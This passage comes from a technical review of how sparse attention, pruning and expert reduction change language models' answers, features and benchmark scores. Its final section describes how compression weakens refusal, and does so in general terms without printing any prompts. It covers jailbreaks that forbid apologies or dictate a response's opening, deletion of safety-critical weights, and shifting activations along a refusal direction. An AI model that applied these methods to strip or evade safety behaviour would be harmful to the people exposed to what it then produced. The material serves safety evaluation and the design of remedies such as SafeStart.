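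2. **Gated dense.** Swish multiplies the gate value $z_j=g_j\cdot x$ by $\sigma(z_j)$, a number between zero and one. The conversion replaces this number with $\sigma(p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the predictor's score:

$$h_j=z_j\,\sigma(p_j)\,(u_j\cdot x)$$

The predictor is too small to imitate the gate perfectly, so the network adapts to its errors while all the neurons still run.
3. **Gated top-k.** The layer divides its neurons into 224 banks of 64 and keeps the 16 highest-scoring neurons in each, or 3,584 in total. Each neuron is either kept or dropped, which leaves training no slope to follow, so the method substitutes a smooth slope near the cut-off. Training can then still adjust the scores to reduce the error in predicting text.

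In a test on a model with 200 million parameters, this order gave a lower loss than selecting neurons directly by their native scores.

The table compares the result with a dense model trained on a similar amount of similar data, and with a naive sparse version of that model that keeps only the largest quarter of its activations. The dense model is the control that Yin and Li's comparison lacked.

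| Test | Dense companion | Naive sparsity | Trained sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.0 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 29.7 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.7 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| AIME 2024 (harder problems) | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 72.6 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programs) | 34.4 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 71.9 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
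| RULER (long texts), 16K | 89.3 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

Training recovered most of the lost performance on the easier tests but much less on the hardest ones. The 5.9-point gain on BBH is hard to attribute to sparsity because the two runs also differed in weight decay, a training setting. Some of the gains and losses may come from that difference or from chance.

The average RULER score obscures a large gap between the sparse model and its dense companion on one task, finding the ten most common words in a long list. The two were nearly equal on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, but on texts of 12,800 to 16,384 tokens the dense model found 92.5% of the words and the sparse model 58.3%. Huang, Shi and colleagues traced much of this gap to the seventh layer. Using dense activations there while the model processed the prompt raised the sparse model's score to 80.2%.

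In a separate test, the repair was applied only to the final question and the start of the answer. The score on the word task recovered from 13.3% to 93.3%, but MMLU fell from 70.2% to 63.2%. The repair also did not help the sparse model find a single fact in a long text, a task on which the sparse model scored 71% and the dense model 86%.

The GPU code from Huang, Shi and colleagues still computes the full gate and up matrices before discarding three-quarters of the results, so they did not measure a fourfold speedup. The full saving depends on specialized code or chips.

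### How DeepSeek made attention sparse

The computation needed for dense attention grows with the square of the text's length, so it becomes very large for long texts. A text of 131,072 tokens (128K) has about 8.6 billion token pairs for each attention head. If each token attends to at most 2,048 others, fewer than 270 million pairs remain, about one in 32.

The difficulty is finding the right 2,048 tokens without first computing dense attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a solution from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which adds a small scoring network, the indexer, to each attention layer. The indexer gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

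$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The indexer computes its own small queries, keys and weights ($q$, $k$ and $w$). It still scores every pair, so its computation also grows with the square of the length. But it has few heads and can use 8-bit arithmetic, so each pair takes much less computation. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer's computation becomes a significant part of the total for very long texts.

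DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, a mixture of experts with dense attention. In the first stage, it froze everything except the indexers. For each token, it added up the dense attention shares across all heads, scaled them to sum to one, and trained the indexer to match this distribution. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. Attention stayed dense during this stage, so the model's outputs did not change.

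In the second stage, each token attended to only the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores, and the whole model trained for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. The main network learned from the error in predicting text, while the indexer still learned only from the attention shares of the selected tokens. DeepSeek kept attention sparse in all later training, including the stage that shapes how the model responds to users.

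When a text has at most 2,048 tokens, the selection keeps all of them, so any change in behaviour on short prompts must come from the training that accompanied the conversion.

### How far the output moves

For longer texts, we can calculate the immediate error in one attention head. Suppose the kept tokens hold a share $m$ of the dense attention. Let $\mu_K$ be the average value of the kept tokens and $\mu_D$ that of the dropped ones, both weighted by attention. Dense attention returns $m\mu_K+(1-m)\mu_D$. Sparse attention rescales the kept shares to sum to one and returns $\mu_K$. The output therefore shifts by

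$$\mu_K-\big(m\mu_K+(1-m)\mu_D\big)=(1-m)(\mu_K-\mu_D)$$

*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity and derives bounds from it.

Here is a case with four earlier tokens, of which we keep two:

| | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | 4th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
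| Value | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Kept | yes | yes | no | no |

Dense attention gives 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 3. The kept tokens receive $m=0.8$ of the attention, and their attention-weighted average value is 2/0.8 = 2.5. The average for the dropped tokens is 1/0.2 = 5. Dropping them lowers the output from 3 to 2.5, which matches 0.2 × (2.5 − 5) = −0.5. If their average had also been 2.5, dropping them would not have changed the output.

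The error is small when a few tokens hold nearly all the attention, as when the model looks up one fact, but it can be large when attention is spread over many tokens. For example, if 129,024 of a text's 131,072 tokens were dropped and each held one millionth of the attention, the dropped tokens would hold 13% of it in total. DeepSeek's indexer also chooses one set of tokens for all heads, so it may drop a token that matters a lot to one head but little to the others.

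*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports an experiment that isolates this error. The researchers trained indexers for a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and switched to sparse attention without changing any other weights. The RULER score fell from 93.0 to 90.1 at 32K tokens and from 79.2 to 71.4 at 128K. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, the 128K score was 0.35 points below the original.

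The drop of almost eight points before joint training shows that leaving tokens out loses information, though the training then makes up for most of the loss. The same report calls the method "lossless by construction", which is true only in the sense that the indexer can select any earlier token, so none is permanently out of reach.

Choosing tokens by content still works far better than a fixed rule. The GLM researchers also converted a 9-billion-parameter model so that every second layer attended only to a window of nearby tokens. Even after 190 billion tokens of training, its RULER score with a 128K-token context was 44.9, compared with 75.3 for the original. Choosing more carefully which layers to restrict raised the score to 69.6.

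### Tests of parity

DeepSeek compared V3.2-Exp, its first release with sparse attention, with V3.1-Terminus after giving both the same later training, and found no substantial loss on short or long tasks. The two models also had close scores in November 2025 on ChatbotArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. In an outside test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher. But it had also trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which could have offset some damage from the conversion.

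Zhipu converted GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, with a similar warm-up and 20 billion tokens of sparse training, about 1/47 of what DeepSeek used. At 128K tokens, the sparse version scored higher on questions about a passage (86.0 against 79.7) and lower on questions that require combining several passages (63.0 against 66.3). When the researchers fine-tuned the sparse and dense versions on identical data, the two tied in training loss and on benchmarks. The additional training text can explain little of this result. For smaller models, *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) describes attaching indexers with 100 to 400 million training tokens.

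Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled comparison in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. They trained three versions of a mixture of experts with 109 billion parameters, each on 3 trillion tokens. The first had dense attention throughout. The second was sparse almost from the start, after a short indexer warm-up. They trained the third with dense attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then converted it to sparse attention during the last 400 billion. In the sparse versions, the indexer selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens, again 2,048 in total, separately for each of four groups of heads.

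| Test | Dense | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 75.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| RULER, 8K | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

Across 30 such tests of text, images and video, the converted model beat the dense one on 14, lost on 15 and tied on one. The model that was sparse from the start beat the dense one on 24. Sparse attention therefore did no visible harm to average performance at this scale. The converted model's losses in mathematics and programming look more like a result of switching late, though one run of each kind isn't enough to be sure.

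After another 140 billion tokens of training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128K, against 72.0 for the dense one. But Lai and colleagues say a gap in long-text retrieval still needs fixing. At a million tokens, their attention needs 28.4 times less arithmetic per token. On an H800 GPU, it processed prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

These comparisons all concern scores, preferences or training loss. They don't count how many individual answers changed, and they don't test refusal.

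### What the lower bound proves

Ding (2026) reports in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* that the developers of six major open-weight model families had adopted some form of sparse attention by October 2026. Ding argues that this was a mistake and proves that sparse attention has a limitation that dense attention does not have.

The proof uses Andreev's function. Its input is a table of $N$ random bits and several blocks of random bits. Each block gives one binary digit of an address, and that digit is 1 if the block contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The function outputs the table entry at that address. For example, suppose the table is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the blocks are 10 and 11. The first block has one 1 and the second has two, so the address is 10 in binary, which is 2. Counting from zero, entry 2 of the table is 1. Changing any one bit in a block changes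 the address.

Two layers of dense attention can solve this puzzle perfectly. The first counts the ones in every block, and the second looks up the entry. Ding considers a network with $L$ sparse layers, in which each token selects $k$ others and stores $B$ bits, and proves that if $k^{L-1}B$ is far smaller than $N$, the network does hardly better than guessing on random inputs, even with perfect training. This holds even when $k^L$ exceeds $N$, so information from every token could in principle reach the output. The network can neither finish computing the address before the last layer nor carry the whole table to that layer.

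The same paper proves that sparse attention solves the puzzle exactly once $k^{L-1}\ge N$. With $k=2{,}048$, three layers are enough for a table of four million bits, which is longer than the texts these models usually handle. GLM-5 has 80 layers, so the limit doesn't apply to current models on this puzzle, although the construction doesn't show that ordinary training would find the solution. Extending the proof to deeper networks with realistic values of $k$ would require progress on an old open problem about circuits. Ding also leaves open how many dense layers a mixed design would need to avoid the limit.

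Ding also suggests that sparse attention helps explain why open-weight models have fallen behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Ding estimates about six by late 2026. The lag grew as developers adopted sparse attention, but Ding acknowledges that computing power and training data also play a role. The argument also assumes that the leading closed models use dense attention, and Ding gives no evidence that they do. Lai and colleagues tested the effect of sparse attention more directly by holding the training budget fixed, and the model with sparse attention from the start did slightly better than the dense one.

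## Whether the converted network gives the same answers

DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models kept roughly the same scores after the switch to sparse attention, but equal scores can hide flips. Suppose a network gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after conversion:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 240 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, yet 120 verdicts have flipped, or 12%. If $b$ of $N$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, then

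$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{c-b}{N},\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{b+c}{N}$$

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between gains and losses, so in this example accuracy could stay at 70% with a flip rate anywhere from zero to 60%. The network may also now give different wrong answers to some of the 240 questions it got wrong both times, and the flip rate doesn't count those changes.

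Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test. The median flip rate was 12%, about five times the typical change in accuracy. Some answers had flipped in 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy. Singh's own experiments use quantization, so the figures may not carry over to pruned models.

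Flips also make measured accuracy less certain. If 120 of 1,000 answers flip at random, the net change in correct answers typically varies by about √120 ≈ 11, or 1.1 percentage points. Singh calculates that at this flip rate, a test needs 1,855 questions to show reliably that accuracy has changed by less than two points, even if the true change is zero.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Damage to a network can correct almost as many answers as it spoils. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, explain this with the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and the next. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's margin averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance can more easily overturn a small margin, and one form of 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right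 ones.

These rates account for only part of the cancellation. A model with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones would lose 35 right answers and change about 40 wrong ones. If it chose at random among the three other options for those 40, about 13 would become right and accuracy would fall by 2.2 points. Dutta and colleagues point out that the right option is often more likely than one in three. They also treat losses of up to two points as negligible, so the cancellation doesn't need to be exact.

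The same study covers pruning, though in less detail. As Wanda removed more weights from Llama-2-13B, the model's MMLU accuracy barely changed while flips rose steadily. Deleting the last layers one by one increased flips almost linearly.

The most direct evidence on uncertainty comes from quantized models. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on tests of social bias, and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. It measured uncertainty by entropy, on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for equal probabilities. With two options, a split of 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.29 and a split of 80 to 20 has 0.72. Answers with entropy above 0.66 changed 10 to 20% of the time, while on most of the tests fewer than 2% of answers below 0.33 changed.

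Hua and colleagues also used preference training to make a model less certain before quantization, and quantization then changed more of its answers. When they revised the paper, they removed "drives" from its original title, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. Removing the causal claim was reasonable, since such training may change more than a model's certainty.

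### Changed words and changed answers

A written answer can change at any token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often the most likely next token changed in 802 altered copies of 19 models, including some that were pruned and some with layers removed. Each copy read the same text as its original, so a change at one token could not affect later tokens.

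The share of changed tokens closely followed the total variation between the two models' predictions. For a single token, this is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\text{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|$$

If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the converted model gives them 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the total variation is 0.06 and the first choice changes. Over many tokens, the share of first choices that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation.

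Even a small rate of changed token choices can alter most long answers. If each token choice had an independent 2% chance of changing, only 13% of 100-token answers would stay the same word for word. Felicio found that changes tend to cluster, so the true share of unchanged answers should be somewhat higher.

The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of the harm they do. In Gemma-3-4B, magnitude pruning and Wanda changed nearly the same share of token choices on a set of school mathematics problems, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. A changed token may just replace a word with a synonym, or it may alter a digit on which the rest of the solution depends.

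### The examples that pruned networks forget

Research on this question began with image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity, removing weights gradually during training. They called an image a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE, if the label that most of the pruned networks gave it differed from the label that most of the dense ones gave it. The table shows their results on ImageNet, whose test set has about 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. The last column gives the number of classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average.

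| Networks | Accuracy | PIEs | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |

The last row suggests how much disagreement arises without pruning. Rounding weights to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet the 16-bit group still disagreed with the dense group on 2,019 images. Hooker and colleagues describe training a separate group of networks for each method, so most of the disagreement at 30% and 50% sparsity probably comes from the separate training. Chance also explains most of the affected classes in the 30% row, because a test at the 5% level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes even when nothing has changed. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the counts of images and classes are both well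 above these levels.

The forgotten images, called PIEs, were hard even for dense networks, which classified only 39.8% of a sample correctly. In a study with 85 people, participants judged that 20% of PIEs had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, so some of the labels the pruned networks "forgot" were questionable. Participants also judged that 44% of PIEs required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images.

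In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with text. They applied eight pruning methods to BERT, an early Transformer, and to an older kind of network called BiLSTM, again with 30 networks per setting. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the method that kept the most accuracy overall, pruned and unpruned BERT disagreed on 3% of examples at 20% sparsity, 5% at 50% and 13% at 90%. When the researchers instead deleted half the weights at random before training on the task, the two disagreed on 26%.

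The affected texts were longer and harder to read than average, and many were among the examples that influence training most. Hooker and colleagues had concluded that pruning mainly hurts unusual examples, but Tropeano and colleagues found disagreement in both common and rare categories, except the most frequent. Both findings can be true, because a common category may contain unusual examples.

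Both studies compare majority votes of separately trained networks. They show which examples are sensitive to sparsity in general, but they don't compare one trained network before and after conversion.

### Whether rare or common knowledge goes first

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 pruning and quantization methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on factual questions from PopQA, which groups questions by the popularity of their subject. Even mild compression, such as removing 30% of the weights with Wanda, made the models get 22 to 35% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. The models often remained fairly confident in these new mistakes, so a user could not reliably detect them from the models' confidence.

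Pruning cost the models a larger share of their right answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones. When Wu and colleagues deleted 5% of one model's layers, it lost 19% of its right answers about obscure subjects but 38 to 40% of those about better-known ones. With 2:4 and 4:8 sparsity, the share of right answers kept was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure for obscure subjects and 4 to 14 points below it for popular ones. The models still answered more questions about popular subjects correctly, because they had answered far more of them correctly before pruning. The pattern was less consistent on a second test, Head-to-Tail.

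Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found that damaged models lost facts with rare answers first. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including Wanda, SparseGPT and random deletion, and counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. For capital cities, the correlation between a fact's survival and how often the country and capital appear together was typically 0.42. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually chose one that appears more often than the right one.

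They trace the conflict to what each study counted. Wu and colleagues grouped facts by the popularity of the subject, and Wang and Bagci by the frequency of the answer. A question about an obscure footballer can have a very common answer, such as Brazil. Among capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival when the country's frequency was held constant, but the reverse was not true. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from capitals. Sorting the PopQA questions by the frequency of their answers would test it directly.

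*ACE-Compression* (2026) also suggests that sparse models lose more rare knowledge than common knowledge. They kept less of their original score on RoleEval, which tests specialized knowledge about particular figures, than on C-Eval, which covers broad academic subjects. But the tests differ in more than the rarity of the knowledge, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of rare and common facts within one test.

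Wang and Bagci's results also qualify the finding about uncertainty. Tasks on which the original model had small margins failed earlier in every model. But within the two sets of facts they studied, a fact's margin barely predicted whether it would survive pruning (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). Whether it survived random damage was a much better predictor (correlations of about 0.7). Margins may have predicted survival poorly because Wang and Bagci measured them between given options, while the models had to write these answers unaided.

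The order of failure also changes with the kind of task and the degree of sparsity. Wang and Bagci's order did not hold reliably for long answers. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-30B running fewer than its usual eight experts per token. With six experts, the model kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions, a smaller share than on longer writing tasks. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge questions but only 13.5% on mathematics and programming.

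A pruned model that no longer gives the right answer may still rank it highly. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruning mostly changed which answer came first. When the pruned model could recognize an answer but no longer produce it, the answer's first token had typically fallen from first place to third or fourth. Of 560 questions that the model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, it answered 30% correctly at least once in ten random attempts. Across all questions, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose the likeliest token, but the share answered correctly at least once in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

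A network may lose memorized text more easily than general ability. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that deleting redundant attention heads greatly reduced how much training text models could reproduce word for word. The models largely kept their benchmark performance, but the researchers had used the same benchmark to choose the heads.

### Which internal features survive

Two networks can give the same answer for different reasons, so some researchers compare their internal activations. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that describes each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

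$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad x\approx W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Researchers call the directions "features" and hope each stands for something recognizable, such as a mention of a city.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained one autoencoder on a model's original activations and another on its activations after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the other autoencoder were each other's closest match and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table compares the 20% of features that were active least often with the 20% active most often.

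| Model and pruning | Perplexity | Rarest features surviving | Most frequent features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64.2 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |

Rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones in nearly all the conditions tested. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share their weights with many others, so pruning is more likely to disturb them. This result doesn't settle the dispute about rare facts, because recalling a rare fact may depend on many features that are active all the time.

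The method itself may also produce part of the pattern. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starts shared at most about 4% of their features by this measure. The comparisons between original and pruned models used a single random seed. If the two autoencoders in each comparison started from the same random values, rarely active features might match because they received fewer updates and stayed closer to those values. Repeating the comparisons with different seeds would test this.

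Surviving features were also no more important to the output than those that were lost. Borobia and colleagues switched off single features and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The 100 best-matched features and the 100 worst-matched ones had effects that differed by at most 1.2%. Feature survival did not track performance either. In Gemma 3 1B at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning but left the model with a much higher perplexity.

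A more direct approach is to test a circuit, a group of components that together perform a task. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Sumanathilaka (2026) found that removing whole components can break a circuit in two ways, called zeroing and inversion. Perplexity can make a model with an inverted circuit look less damaged than it is, and a circuit can fail even when its components remain. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the components and see how the output changes.

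### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

Circuits in dense networks are hard to trace because so many weights take part in each computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights held at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. These models were not converted from finished dense networks.

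For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall. To close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, one model used two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, the other registered whether it was single or double, and the attention head copied that information to the end of the string.

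Gao and colleagues then linked a sparse model to an existing dense one with bridges, which are learned maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. There is a bridge before each attention and feed-forward layer. During training, some computations start in one model and continue in the other, and the loss penalizes any difference from the dense model's output.

With a bridge in place, a researcher can change one meaningful number in the sparse model and translate the change for the dense model:

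$$\Delta h_{\text{dense}}=D\,\Delta h_{\text{sparse}}$$

where $D$ is the part of the bridge that maps back. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and added the translated change for "single". The probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they made a line ending in "return True" look to the model like one ending in "while True", which should be followed by a colon. The probability of a colon rose too, but less steeply.

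The steering tests are better evidence of shared computation than the low training error, since a bridge could learn to translate between two quite different procedures. They show that the dense model uses the translated direction roughly as the sparse circuit predicts. But they cover only two hand-picked features in four-layer models, so most of the computation could still differ. In a separate comparison, one circuit averaged information about brackets over the whole text, which suggested that a very long list would confuse the sparse model. Such lists did confuse it, and they also confused dense models of similar ability.

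Similar interventions could test a pruned network more simply. If it has had no further training, its remaining neurons keep their old positions, so researchers can swap activations between the original and the pruned version without learning a bridge. Weight-sparse models, by contrast, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the computing needed by training a bridged model only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as refusal, deception or goal-seeking, but so far they have tested bridges only on simple Python tasks.

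## Whether refusal and fairness survive conversion

If conversion makes a model answer a harmful request it used to refuse, that can do more harm than a changed answer to a quiz question, and accuracy tests don't detect it. In several studies of how sparsity affects refusal, some sparse models complied with more harmful requests than their originals did, while others refused more.

### Why refusal can fail while accuracy holds

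Refusal seems to depend on a small part of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for safety but not for general usefulness. Removing these weights, a small share of the network, destroyed the models' safety but left them about as useful as before. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, describe later studies that traced refusal to a few thousand neurons, and show that further training can spread refusal more widely through the network.

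Wei and colleagues looked for these weights deliberately, but a developer who prunes for speed may delete them by accident. Suppose 1,000 of a model's weights matter only for refusal, and the developer deletes half of all the weights. If the choice of weights is unrelated to refusal, about 500 of the 1,000 disappear. But Wanda could delete all 1,000, because web text rarely uses them and so they may all get low scores. Ordinary test questions don't use these weights either, so accuracy would stay the same.

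Refusal also depends on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. An answer that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, while "Sure" usually leads to help. If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.52 and "Sure" 0.48, moving 0.03 from "I" to "Sure" reverses their order. A model that always picks the likeliest token may then write a complete harmful answer. Other kinds of training can also affect later tokens. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between the 20th and 100th tokens.

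Researchers who count refusals also need to check whether the model refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, and whether it produces text that neither refuses nor helps. Dhoka and colleagues found that deleting layers lowered the refusal rate for unsafe requests in every model family they tested, from 66–97% to 29–51%. But the unpruned Qwen model, which refused 97% of unsafe requests, also refused 51% of harmless ones.

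### Running fewer experts per token

Potraghloo and colleagues made the most carefully controlled measurements of refusal in their study of running mixtures of experts with fewer experts per token. Each original model and its reduced version answered the same 472 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely token, so each request produced a pair of answers to compare. The researchers sent every request plainly, inside the prompt that forbids apologies, and inside a prompt that dictates the opening words of the answer. The last two are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

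The table shows how much the share of harmful responses changed, in percentage points, when seven models ran two-thirds to three-quarters of their usual experts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the responses. The second column shows whether the model rescales the weights of its selected experts to a fixed total.

| Model | Rescales | Harmful before, apologies forbidden | Change, plain request | Change, apologies forbidden | Change, opening dictated |
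|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | no | 46.6% | 0.0 | +18.4 | +6.8 |
| OLMoE | no | 24.2% | −0.6 | +9.5 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 43.6% | +3.4 | +6.6 | −2.3 |
| Ling-lite | yes | 41.7% | +0.8 | +0.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | yes | 6.6% | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 10.0% | 0.0 | −4.2 | −3.6 |
| Moonlight | yes | 86.9% | −4.9 | −5.3 | −0.6 |

MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points throughout. Even a refusal test could have missed the largest rise, because Qwen1.5-MoE's overall rate on plain requests did not change.

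The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek-V2-Lite than for Qwen1.5-MoE. When two human annotators counted only clearly harmful responses, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate of harmful responses rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance. When they also counted partial compliance, the rate rose by 4.7 points, which was statistically significant.

Some responses also flipped in the other direction, which the net changes don't show. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 responses turned from safe to harmful when apologies were forbidden. The net rise of 18.4 points is about 87 responses, so around 14 must have turned from harmful to safe. Two runs of the unmodified model differed on only 20 labels.

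None of the three models with significant rises under this jailbreak rescales the weights of the selected experts. In the earlier router example, the top two experts had shares of 0.61 and 0.22. Without rescaling, dropping the second lowers the total from 0.83 to 0.61, which shrinks the layer's output. Rescaling would keep the total constant.

Potraghloo and colleagues later added two more models that don't rescale, bringing the total to nine. Compliance rose in these two as well after more experts were removed. Among the four models that rescale, only Qwen3 got significantly worse under this jailbreak, and only when it was left with two of its eight experts, at which point its accuracy had also collapsed.

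The researchers then tested the two effects separately. Keeping every expert but shrinking their weights made all three affected models comply with harmful requests more often. Removing experts while restoring the total weight did so only for Qwen1.5-MoE. For the other two models, the smaller output therefore seems to matter more than the missing experts.

### Where in the response refusal breaks down

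The experiments also support the idea that the first tokens determine whether a model refuses. In 92 of the 101 responses that turned harmful on Qwen1.5-MoE, the first token differed from the original model's. Potraghloo and colleagues then used fewer experts only for the prompt and first token, and generated the rest with the original model. This reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful responses on Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% on OLMoE.

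They also looked at the activations behind that first token. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, and removing it stops the model from refusing. Running fewer experts shifted the activations at the last prompt token along this direction, towards the values typical of harmless requests. Shifting them back removed 97% of the increase due to the first token on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE, whereas shifts in random directions did not. Imposing the shift towards harmless values on the original models reproduced 100% of the increase on Qwen1.5-MoE and 75% on OLMoE.

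Other ways of reducing the number of experts had different effects. Top-p routing, which adds experts until their total weight reaches a threshold, raised harmful compliance by up to 30.1 points and also lost more accuracy. Skipping experts with relatively small weights did not significantly raise harmful compliance. It kept more experts at the last prompt token, which fits the evidence that this position matters most.

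### Running all the experts at the start

The remedy, SafeStart, runs the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to fewer. The table gives the change in harmful responses, again in percentage points and with apologies forbidden. The researchers had not used the 889 new requests to design the method, and they settled on their analysis before generating any responses to them.

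| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests, fewer experts throughout | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| Original requests, SafeStart | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| New requests, fewer experts throughout | +21.4 | +5.8 | +10.3 |
| New requests, SafeStart | +0.6 | +2.6 | +0.8 |

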